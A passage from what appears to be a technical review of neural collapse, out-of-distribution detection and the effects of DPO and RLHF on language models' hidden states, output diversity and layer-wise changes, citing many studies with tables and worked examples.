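The layers also differed in other ways, however, since the projector comes later and has fixed weights. A fairer test changes only one component. When Harun and colleagues replaced the fixed projector in VGG17 with a trainable one, NC1 rose from 0.39 to 0.50 and the false positive rate rose from 65% to 74%. Removing the division by length instead raised NC1 to 0.58 and the false positive rate to 69%. Both results fit the claim that collapse helps detection.

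Their other experiments do not fit it as well:

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 at projector | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights also fixed as a simplex | 0.09 | 69.5% |
| No entropy regularisation | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| Main version | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| No division by length | 0.58 | 68.9% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% |

The main version has the lowest false positive rate, though three of the others have tighter classes. Fixing the classifier's weights made the classes more than four times as tight, as measured by NC1, but detection got worse. Across all ten versions of VGG17 with a projector, the rank correlation between NC1 and the false positive rate is only about 0.07.

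Entropy regularisation also complicates the trade-off. It weakened collapse in the encoder as intended, raising NC1 from 1.31 to 2.18, and reduced the transfer error from 44.6% to 41.9%, but it also improved detection at both the encoder and the projector. The tables give no error bars, so differences of two or three points may be noise. Noise is less likely to explain the result for the one-layer projector, which failed to flag 22 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images than the main version did, although its classes were about as tight.

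Even the best version is a poor detector, because it misses 65% of the unfamiliar images.

### Two clusters and an unfamiliar input

The image results seem to conflict with the argument that feature collapse removes the differences that would reveal an unfamiliar input, but a two-dimensional example shows how both can be right.

Two classes might have means at $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$ and a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. An unfamiliar input at $(10,4)$ would be two standard deviations from the nearer mean. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs has a threshold of about 2.45 standard deviations, so it would miss this input.

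Training now tightens both clusters to a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfamiliar input could end up in either of two places:

| | Position | Distance from nearest mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tightening | $(10,4)$ | 2 standard deviations | Missed |
| After, off the axis | $(10,4)$ | 8 standard deviations | Detected |
| After, on a cluster | $(10,0.5)$ | 1 standard deviation | Missed |

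An unfamiliar input becomes easy to detect if it stays off the axis that joins the clusters. But if training pulls it onto a cluster, detection fails. About 61% of that cluster's own members then lie further from the mean than the input does, so any distance threshold strict enough to flag the input would flag them too.

The familiar data is identical in the two outcomes, with NC1 falling from 0.02 to 0.00125 and effective rank from about 1.17 to 1.02, so no measurement of familiar inputs alone can distinguish them. Tighter clusters help detection only if unfamiliar inputs land outside them.

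An outside detector can also flag an input that the network classifies confidently. In a collapsed network, the classifier's weight vectors lie along the axis, so its output scores depend only on the horizontal coordinate, which is 10 in both outcomes. The network therefore gives the input at $(10,4)$ the same confident prediction as an ordinary member of the right-hand class, while a detector that uses the whole vector flags it.

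*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a way to check whether a model gives unfamiliar inputs the same vectors as familiar ones. The check fits a density to the familiar vectors, then compares the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two ranges don't overlap, no unfamiliar input has the same vector as a familiar one. Overlap is less conclusive, since two points on opposite sides of a cluster can have the same density.

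Harun and colleagues' datasets probably include examples of both outcomes. On photographs of flowers, VGG17's false positive rate fell from 82% at the encoder to 42% at the projector. On photographs of aircraft, it was above 99% at both. One of the training categories is "wing", so the network may have classified the aircraft as wings, though Harun and colleagues did not test this. On the pets dataset, the projector's false positive rate was 76%. Many of the pictures in that dataset show dogs, and the training categories include many dog breeds.

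Researchers can also influence where a network places unfamiliar inputs. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) work on methods that fine-tune a network with examples of unfamiliar images. Harun and colleagues describe the paper's loss as pushing familiar and unfamiliar vectors towards right angles. This makes separation a training objective, at least for unfamiliar images that resemble the examples.

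Other work tries to prevent feature collapse without such examples. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* found feature collapse in networks trained with an earlier method that normalises the classifier's output scores. Adding a loss term that makes the network sensitive to distances between vectors improved detection. But *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints, which limit how much a network can shrink or stretch distances, reduced feature collapse and improved detection on simple image tasks, with no significant improvement on harder ones. They also made OOD generalisation worse.

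### Why language models may differ

In the image experiments, an unfamiliar image usually belonged to none of the network's fixed categories. An unprecedented request to a language model uses the same tokens as a routine one, so there may be no new category for a detector to find. The novelty is often in how familiar words are combined, or in the situation they describe.

NECO also needs the familiar classes to leave part of the space unused, which depends partly on the number of classes. Ten class means span at most ten dimensions, which leaves over 500 free in a 512-dimensional network. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the token means can span the whole space. If the projection keeps every direction, every input scores exactly 1, and the score can't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge a related problem when classes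 outnumber dimensions, and recommend multiplying NECO's score by the largest output score in that case too.

Closeness to a weight vector would also reflect how predictable the next token is rather than how familiar the prompt is. "Once upon a time" is very familiar, but it has several continuations, so its hidden state may not align closely with any one token's weight vector. An unfamiliar request's hidden state might align closely with the vector for "Sure" if the tuned model opens almost every reply with that word.

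These problems are smaller if the two classes are requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. The two class means differ along a single direction, which leaves thousands of other dimensions where an unfamiliar prompt could stand out. But an unfamiliar request that looks harmless could fall among the requests to answer, as the aircraft may have fallen among the wings.

The two vision transformers, the networks most like language models, also benefited least. Moving from encoder to projector cut their false positive rates by only 7.7 and 9.2 points, compared with 22.5 points in VGG17. With Harun and colleagues' full method, ViT-Tiny detected unfamiliar images better than an unmodified version, even though its classes were slightly less tightly clustered. These transformers have at most 23 million parameters and learned from labelled images, so they differ greatly from a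 language model trained on comparisons between responses.

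## What the preference loss does to the final hidden state

In image classifiers, neural collapse comes from the training loss, which rewards the network for giving every image of a class the same confident label. The preference loss instead pushes a hidden state along the difference between two tokens' weight vectors. The strength of the push depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, not on where the hidden state lies. Under simple assumptions, this can drive two groups of prompts apart, but it does not draw the prompts within a group together. Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied, but that can happen without compressing the hidden states.

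### The gradient at the first differing token

Suppose the preferred response to a prompt begins with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure". The model has read the same text in both cases, so it predicts both tokens from the same final hidden state $h$. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the two tokens' weight vectors, and let $Z$ be the softmax denominator. The difference between their log-probabilities is

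$$(w_+\cdot h-\log Z)-(w_-\cdot h-\log Z)=(w_+-w_-)\cdot h.$$

The softmax terms cancel, and with them every other token in the vocabulary. The last layer's hidden state at this position affects only this one prediction, so the rest of the DPO loss doesn't depend on it. Write $m=\beta[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]$ for the margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid. Gradient descent then moves $h$ in the direction

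$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial h}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(w_+-w_-).$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. At the first step the margin $m$ is 0, so $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.50. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios gives a margin of 2, and $\sigma(-m)$ drops to 0.12. Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the same weighting in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

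After the first differing token, the cancellation fails because the two responses have different contexts and so different hidden states. For each later token $t$ of the preferred response, the loss pushes the hidden state that predicts $t$ along $w_t-\sum_v P(v)\,w_v$, which points towards $t$'s weight vector and away from the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. For each later token of the rejected response, the loss pushes the hidden state away from that token's weight vector and towards the average.

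*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO by treating hidden states and weight vectors as parameters that training can move freely. Theorists use the same simplification to study neural collapse. Razin and colleagues use it to work out which responses gain probability, and they don't examine whether hidden states cluster.

### From one push to many prompts

The effects on clustering described below are inferred from the gradient, not taken from published results. These inferences use the same simplification, but assume fixed weight vectors and cover only the first token.

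If every pair in the data prefers "Sorry" to "Sure", every prompt has the same $u=w_+-w_-$. All the margins start at 0, so the first step shifts every hidden state by the same vector. The margins therefore stay equal, and each later step also shifts every state equally. This leaves the covariance and effective rank of the hidden states unchanged.

In an ordinary two-class classifier, by contrast, the cross-entropy loss pushes an example along $u$ with strength $1-\sigma(u\cdot h)$, which depends on the example's position. An example at $u\cdot h=0$ gets a push of 0.5, and one at $u\cdot h=4$ gets 0.018. The gap between them shrinks, so the class tightens along $u$. Under DPO the two examples stay 4 apart. SFT uses the cross-entropy loss, so by this argument it is more likely than DPO to tighten clusters.

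Safety data usually contains both kinds of preference, with "Sorry" preferred for harmful requests and "Sure" for harmless ones. The two groups then move rigidly in opposite directions. Say the hidden states have ten dimensions, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the group means lie at $-1$ and $1$ along $u$. Training moves the means to $-4$ and $4$:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
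| Variance within each group, per direction | 1 | 1 |
| Total variance along $u$ | 2 | 17 |
| Effective rank | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Variance within groups relative to squared distance between means | 2.5 | 0.16 |

This is the clearest way for the preference loss to produce something like neural collapse. The ratio in the last row, the standard measure of within-class variation, falls sixteenfold even though no two prompts in the same group have moved closer together. A researcher who reported only that ratio, or only the effective rank, could think the groups had contracted when they had only moved apart. If an unfamiliar prompt moved rigidly with one of the groups, its distance from that group's mean would not change.

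Varied preferences have the opposite effect. If the preferred response is shorter in one pair, uses a metric unit in another and has a different line of code in a third, $w_+-w_-$ points in a different direction each time. When the resulting movements of the hidden states are unrelated to their starting positions, the covariance of the movements adds to the original covariance. For example, hidden states with a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of nine others have an effective rank of about 5.7. Adding a variance of 3 in every direction raises the rank to about 9.0. This would fit the rise that Li and colleagues measured during DPO, though they did not examine the directions of the updates.

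Most real models depart from these assumptions by rescaling the last hidden state to a roughly fixed length before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Shifting every state far in the same direction and then rescaling makes the states point in more similar directions, and shrinks the variance along the direction of the shift faster than the rest. This lowers the effective rank by at most about one.

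The other departure is that a network computes all its hidden states with the same weights, so an update on one prompt moves others too. To first order, Ren and Sutherland write the effect of training on a prompt $x_u$ on the log-probabilities at another prompt $x_o$ as

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss applies to the token scores, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ compares the gradients of the network's outputs at the two prompts, so it measures how similar they are to the network. An unprecedented request that the network treats as similar to routine ones will move with them. Whether training causes feature collapse therefore depends heavily on $\mathcal{K}$, which comes from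 the network and its earlier training and not from the preference loss.

### Why a reward model need not form two clusters

RLHF begins with a reward model trained to score preferred responses above rejected ones. This looks like a two-class problem, and two-class problems are where neural collapse is easiest to reach. But the Bradley–Terry loss never labels a response as good or bad in itself. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note, the preferences it models depend only on differences between rewards. Adding any constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged:

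$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A reward model could score the two responses to one prompt 5 and 3, and those to another prompt $-1$ and $-3$. Both pairs have a gap of 2, so both have a loss of about 0.13, even though the first prompt's rejected response scores 4 points more than the second prompt's preferred one. A classifier trained to label responses as good or bad would need a single threshold that separates both preferred responses from both rejected ones.

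If the score is $v\cdot h$ for some weight vector $v$, the loss is also unaffected by differences between the responses' hidden states that are perpendicular to $v$. The loss doesn't require a reward model to form two clusters, though one may do so, for instance if its data consists entirely of polite answers paired with rude ones. The reward model is also a separate network, so clusters in its hidden states would not imply clusters in the language model's.

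### How RLHF sharpens the answers

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, and a share $p$ of raters prefers the first. A perfect Bradley–Terry reward model scores it $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher, so the optimum raises the odds among raters to the power $1/\beta$. The table gives the probability of the first response:

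| Raters who prefer it | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through the case of 80% and $\beta=0.1$, and report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

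In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model practically ignores the minority's preference even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. They replaced the usual penalty with an entropy bonus and fine-tuned two older models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The divergence between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences fell by 41% and 29%.

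Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes mode collapse. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of expected reward, which the penalty opposes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, reference model and penalty jointly define a target, and that common settings concentrate the target itself on few answers. If two correct solutions earn equal rewards and the reference model finds one nine times as likely as the other, the optimum keeps that ratio.

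Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into a bonus for entropy and a pull towards the reference model, which makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight $\beta$, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model learn more from the reward also weakens the only term that favours variety. With a separate weight of 1 on entropy, the first response in the table's last row would keep its 80%.

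Reaching the optimum moves a prompt's hidden state but does not bring it closer to that of any other prompt. If the two responses differ only in their first token, raising the odds from 1 to $4^{10}$ requires $(w_+-w_-)\cdot h$ to increase by about 13.9. Doubling every hidden state would also sharpen the predictions, raising a token's probability from 73% to 88% in a choice between two, without changing the effective rank.

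### Where DPO differs from the optimum

DPO is meant to reach the same optimum, but with real preference data it rarely does. Most pairs have a single label, so the data looks as if everyone prefers the winner, and increasing the margin always lowers the loss on such a pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove for a simplified setting that the margin grows without limit at every global minimum. Some of these minima give almost no probability to the preferred responses and nearly all of it to responses that never appear in the data. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot prevent it.

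A classifier's cross-entropy loss also has no finite minimum on data it can separate, and neural collapse appears as training keeps lowering that loss. This similarity is the best theoretical reason to look for collapse under DPO. But in the two-group example, the ratio of within-group to between-group variation approaches zero only as the margins become very large. Preference tuning usually stops after a few passes over the data, and the push loses three quarters of its strength by the time the margin reaches 2.

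### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss rewards only the gap between two responses, so the preferred response can become less likely during training. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. In one experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

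The gradient explains how this can happen. A push along $w_+-w_-$ changes the score of any other token $z$ by an amount proportional to $w_z\cdot(w_+-w_-)$. Let the first coordinate stand for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with weight vectors $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,-0.5)$ for "Yes". The push that favours "No" over "Never" is then $(0,-1)$, which only reduces emphasis. It leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes":

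| Hidden state | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,-3)$ | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| $(3,-10)$ | 73% | 0% | 27% |

The loss falls because the log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 3 to 10. The entropy of the output more than doubles, so displacement does not always narrow the output.

For longer responses, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden states of the two responses are. Razin and colleagues sum the hidden states over each response, giving $H_+$ for the preferred response and $H_-$ for the other, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as $H_+\cdot H_- - \lVert H_+\rVert^2$. They trained on subsets of 512 pairs chosen at five levels of this score. On the UltraFeedback preference dataset, subsets with higher scores always produced a larger fall, or a smaller rise, in the log-probability of the preferred responses. Edit distance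 between the two responses did not predict the change.

This suggests that geometry can cause changes in the output as well as result from training. A model that already represents two responses similarly may have trouble raising the probability of one without affecting the other. Razin and colleagues did not test whether training makes the hidden states more similar.

Displacement can also undo safety training. One experiment used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model had written. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this drop. Displacement is therefore another possible reason for a tuned model to comply with a request it should have refused, even if it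 detected that the request was unusual.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe a more direct route to narrow outputs. Lowering the probability of a rejected token has to raise something else, and most of the gain goes to whatever the model already considered most likely. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against a rejected token lowers its score by $\eta(1-P)$, where $P$ is its probability, and raises every other token's score by $\eta$ times that token's own probability. With $\eta=1$ and "D" as the rejected token:

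| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

B and C lose probability although neither was rejected. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common if the responses come from another model or from people. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect grows stronger late in DPO, because by then training has made the rejected responses very unlikely.

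To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response to the same prompts. After eight passes of DPO, which is more than developers normally use, the log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first had risen from $-113$ to $-63$, while the other responses they tracked became less likely. The effect was weaker when they also trained on the rejected responses during SFT, which made those responses less unlikely before DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons.

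Ren and Sutherland attribute the loss of probability in preferred responses under DPO to squeezing. Razin and colleagues dispute this, proving that with one-token responses and a fixed hidden state, the upward push on the preferred token always counteracts the squeezing, so the preferred token never loses probability. The two pushes interact closely at the first differing token because their probability-weighted averages cancel in the gradient. Further into a rejected response, no preferred token shares the rejected token's hidden state, so squeezing can act with less opposition.

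Even there, squeezing does not obviously pull hidden states together. The push towards a stock phrase is three times as strong in a context where the phrase has a probability of 0.9 as in one where it has a probability of 0.3. Contexts where the phrase was already likely therefore move further towards it, which widens the difference between them and the others. This is also an inference from the gradient, and nobody appears to have measured it.

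*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the downward push from the upward one and suggests that the downward push may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised learning.

### Output diversity at each training stage

Two recent studies measured how varied a model's answers to the same prompt are after each stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, and measured how different the answers were in meaning. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten answers per prompt from OLMo-2-7B. Their score is high if a separate base model still finds an answer surprising after reading the other nine, with a discount for incoherent text. The table gives diversity as a share of the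 base model's:

| Model and prompts | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B, general instructions | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B, prompts chosen to elicit variety | 77% | 65% | 63% |

DPO reduced diversity in every row, but SFT accounts for more than half of the total loss in each. The Instruct row is harder to interpret because its SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Diversity therefore rose from 38% to 62% during that stage, and DPO then removed much of the gain. Khoriaty and colleagues describe the drop from SFT to DPO as significant on both sets of prompts, but their table lists a p-value of 1.0 for the general instructions. That value doesn't fit an effect of that size over 150 prompts and is probably an error.

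Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* repeated its measurement on correct answers only, and 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints. On creative writing, the Think model's wording became more varied (its score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while its meaning became less varied (0.54 to 0.20).

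The narrowing seems to begin early in an answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that alignment tuning sharply concentrates probability in the first part of a response, and that written reasoning extends this effect to later parts. Preference pairs are also most likely to push many prompts in the same direction in stock opening phrases.

The measurements of effective rank show a different pattern from these diversity results. In Tülu 3.1, rank rose during SFT and DPO, the two stages in which the OLMo models lost most of their diversity. Rank fell during RLVR, which changed the OLMo models' diversity little. Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity. Because the rank and diversity figures come from different models, they cannot prove that the two are independent, but they don't support using narrow outputs as evidence of compressed hidden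 states. Khoriaty and colleagues have released the answers they sampled at each stage, so measuring effective rank on the same four OLMo-2 checkpoints would provide a direct comparison.

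## Whether the change is concentrated in late layers

According to the collapse account, the effect of preference tuning is in the late layers. In some models, the largest differences between the tuned and untuned versions are indeed there. But in most experiments that train or alter one part of a network at a time, early or middle layers matter more. These results can both be right because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Changing the weights of layer 5 alters the hidden states at layer 30, even if layer 30's own weights stay the same. The layers where two models differ most are therefore not necessarily the ones that cause the tuned behaviour.

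### Where tuned and untuned models differ

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the change is concentrated in late layers. It compared four pairs of 32-layer models. Each pair had an instruction-tuned model and a version of it that was also preference-tuned. *MENTIS* shares authors with *SPINAL*, where Das and colleagues reported contraction in late layers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

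For each prompt, they record a hidden state for every token at layer $\ell$, subtract the average, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $C_\ell$. With $T$ tokens, they then compute

$$M_\ell=\frac1T\,C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1},\qquad \tau_\ell=\Big\lVert\tfrac12\big(M_\ell-M_\ell^\top\big)\Big\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They call $\tau_\ell$ torsion. It measures how much the hidden states turn between one layer and the next. The peak layer is the one where torsion rises most from the instruction-tuned model to the preference-tuned one.

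| Model pair | Average peak layer | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 30.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2 | 3.1 |

The peaks for OLMo and Tülu are in late layers and barely vary from prompt to prompt. The OLMo result is especially useful because it comes from comparing the released SFT and DPO checkpoints, which differ only by preference tuning.

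The Llama and Mistral results count against a general rule, but they are hard to interpret. Llama's peaks average layer 20.3, but their standard deviation of 13.4 means that many of them lie near the two ends of the network rather than around layer 20. If they were spread evenly over all 32 layers, the standard deviation would be only about 9. For example, if 60% of prompts peaked at layer 31 and 40% at layer 4, the average would be 20.2 and the standard deviation 13.2.

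It is also unclear which models these two pairs contain. For Llama and for Mistral, an appendix lists a single checkpoint as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-tuned model. The list is probably wrong, because comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, while the reported differences for these pairs are at least 0.0016.

Saha and colleagues conclude that the peak depends on a model's architecture. But Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share an architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, and the two pairs have very different results. If that difference is real, the post-training recipe is a more likely reason for it than architecture.

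Even a clear late peak in torsion would not be evidence of compression, because a layer that shrinks all its hidden states by the same factor has a symmetric $M_\ell$ and zero torsion. The increases are also small, at 0.002 to 0.008 on a starting value of about 0.98. Saha and colleagues describe their results as correlational and recommend intervening at the peak layers to test whether those layers affect behaviour.

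Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, found a different pattern in Tülu 3. They ran Wikipedia text through the base model and the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, then sorted the hidden states at each layer into clusters. Token $i$ has a list of membership weights $P_i$, one for each cluster. To compare two models, they check whether pairs of tokens that belong together in one also belong together in the other:

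$$s_P(i,j)=1-\tfrac12\lVert P_i-P_j\rVert_1,\qquad \text{alignment}=1-\operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\big|s_P(i,j)-s_Q(i,j)\big|.$$

Here $Q$ holds the membership weights in the second model. In most comparisons, including SFT with DPO, alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed low until about layer 22. It then recovered gradually before dropping sharply at the final layer. At layer 15, more of the SFT model's clusters had no counterpart in the DPO model, and some of the closest matches made little sense, such as a cluster of name beginnings paired with a cluster of equality symbols.

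The same model family appears to change most at layer 30 by one measure, and in the middle and at the very end by another. The studies also used different text. Saha and colleagues used prompts about values and safety, which are closer to preference-tuning data.

Cluster alignment stayed above 0.8 throughout, but this is weak evidence that the clusters stayed similar. Two unrelated ways of sorting tokens into ten equal clusters would agree on 82% of pairs, because most pairs fall in different clusters both times. A change in the number or size of the clusters could also move the score. How the score varies across layers is more informative than how high it is, though this pattern comes from a single model family.

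The drop at layer 15 was much larger between the base model and later stages than between the later stages themselves. Specht and colleagues also found that SFT changed the model more than DPO or RLVR did. Comparisons between a base model and a finished assistant, like those in *SPINAL*, may therefore mostly measure the effect of SFT.

SFT alone can concentrate change in the late layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared base models with their SFT versions and found that the cosine similarity of their hidden states fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between their average hidden states rose steeply over the last five layers. In both the base and SFT models, measures such as effective rank behaved differently in roughly the last fifth of the network than in earlier layers, so a late shift in these measures is partly a feature of language models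 in general.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-tuning methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probes worked best in the early-to-middle or middle-to-late layers, depending on the model. DPO made the two kinds of response harder to separate in two of the three models. The probes show where preference information is easiest to read, which may not be where tuning changed the model most or where the behaviour originates.

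### Which layers cause the tuned behaviour

Training only some layers is a direct way to test how much different layers matter. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example conversations, then applied DPO to either its top or its bottom layers, freezing the rest. The table gives the models' win rates on two benchmarks of responses to user requests.

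| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.06% | 3.6% |
| Top layer | 4.03% | 8.2% |
| Top three | 4.05% | 10.4% |
| Bottom layer | 14.94% | 24.8% |
| Bottom three | 16.38% | 25.3% |
| All layers | 20.16% | 26.2% |

Training the bottom layer alone produced 94% of the full Arena-Hard gain and 69% of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. Zhu and colleagues also inserted a copy of the bottom layer below the original stack and trained only the copy. This model scored 24.4% on Arena-Hard and 20.45% on AlpacaEval 2, about as well as the model with all layers trained. It therefore learned the preferred behaviour without any change to the late layers' weights.

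The comparison between the top and bottom layers is less fair than it looks, because a change in the top layer passes through only the unembedding matrix, while a change in the bottom layer first passes through 31 more layers, which can turn it into many kinds of change in the output. The bottom layer could therefore be the more powerful place to intervene even if ordinary DPO, which can change every layer, mainly changes other layers.

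Training only the top layers might also work better with other settings, since Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison at just one learning rate and one value of $\beta$. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the Arena-Hard score of all-layer DPO from 31.0% to 45.5%. Training only the top layers of Llama lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, below the SFT model's, which suggests that this training did some damage.

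Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025, revised 2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, address part of this problem by also examining models in which every layer could learn. They trained with LoRA, which learns small corrections to the weights, called adapters. In one set of runs, they placed adapters in only one block of adjacent layers. In another, they trained adapters in all layers and then switched off those outside a chosen third of the network. The table shows what share of the all-layer improvement in DPO loss each part achieved on new preference pairs.

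| Part of the network | Qwen2.5-7B, trained alone | Qwen2.5-7B, kept alone | Llama-3.1-8B, trained alone | Llama-3.1-8B, kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 7% | 16% | 60% | 50% |
| Middle | 85% | 77% | 79% | 65% |
| Late | 41% | 29% | 30% | 13% |

The middle third did best in both models by both methods. The late third did better than the early third in Qwen and worse in Llama, so the result doesn't support a general preference for early layers either. The shares in each column add up to more than 100%, so the parts can partly substitute for one another.

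Chen and colleagues tested placement more fairly by keeping the number of trainable parameters the same. Concentrating the adapters in the middle layers gave a lower DPO loss than spreading them over all layers, but a lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. Two language models used as judges preferred the spread-out version of Llama. The early layers seem to have mattered most for the quality of that version's answers. Switching off the early third of its adapters lowered quality by 0.455 on a five-point scale, while switching off the middle or late third had no clear effect.

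These runs were much lighter than the post-training of a released assistant. They used 10,000 preference pairs, adapted only the attention weights, and reduced the loss from 0.693 to about 0.674 in Qwen and 0.655 in Llama. Training all the weights for longer could distribute the change differently across layers.

### Patching one layer at a time

*Alignment is Localized* used activation patching, which tests a trained model without training it again. The experiment ran the same text through Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, then replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's. The outcome was the change in

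$$\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Across 80 preference pairs, the effect was greatest around layer 8 of 16 and small in the early and late layers.

This is an intervention, so it goes beyond measuring where the models differ. But the small effect in late layers is puzzling, because the tuned model's last hidden state already includes the effects of all its earlier layers. If the patch replaces the hidden states at every position, patching the last layer should make the base model predict almost exactly what the tuned model predicts, so the effect there should roughly equal the whole difference between the two models. A larger effect at layer 8 would mean that the patched model favours the preferred responses more strongly than the tuned model does. This could happen if the base model's later layers respond abnormally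 to hidden states from another model.

The paper also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), meaning that the gain from patching was smaller when the models were further apart at that layer. This does not fit a simple account in which the difference at layer 8 carries the preferred behaviour.

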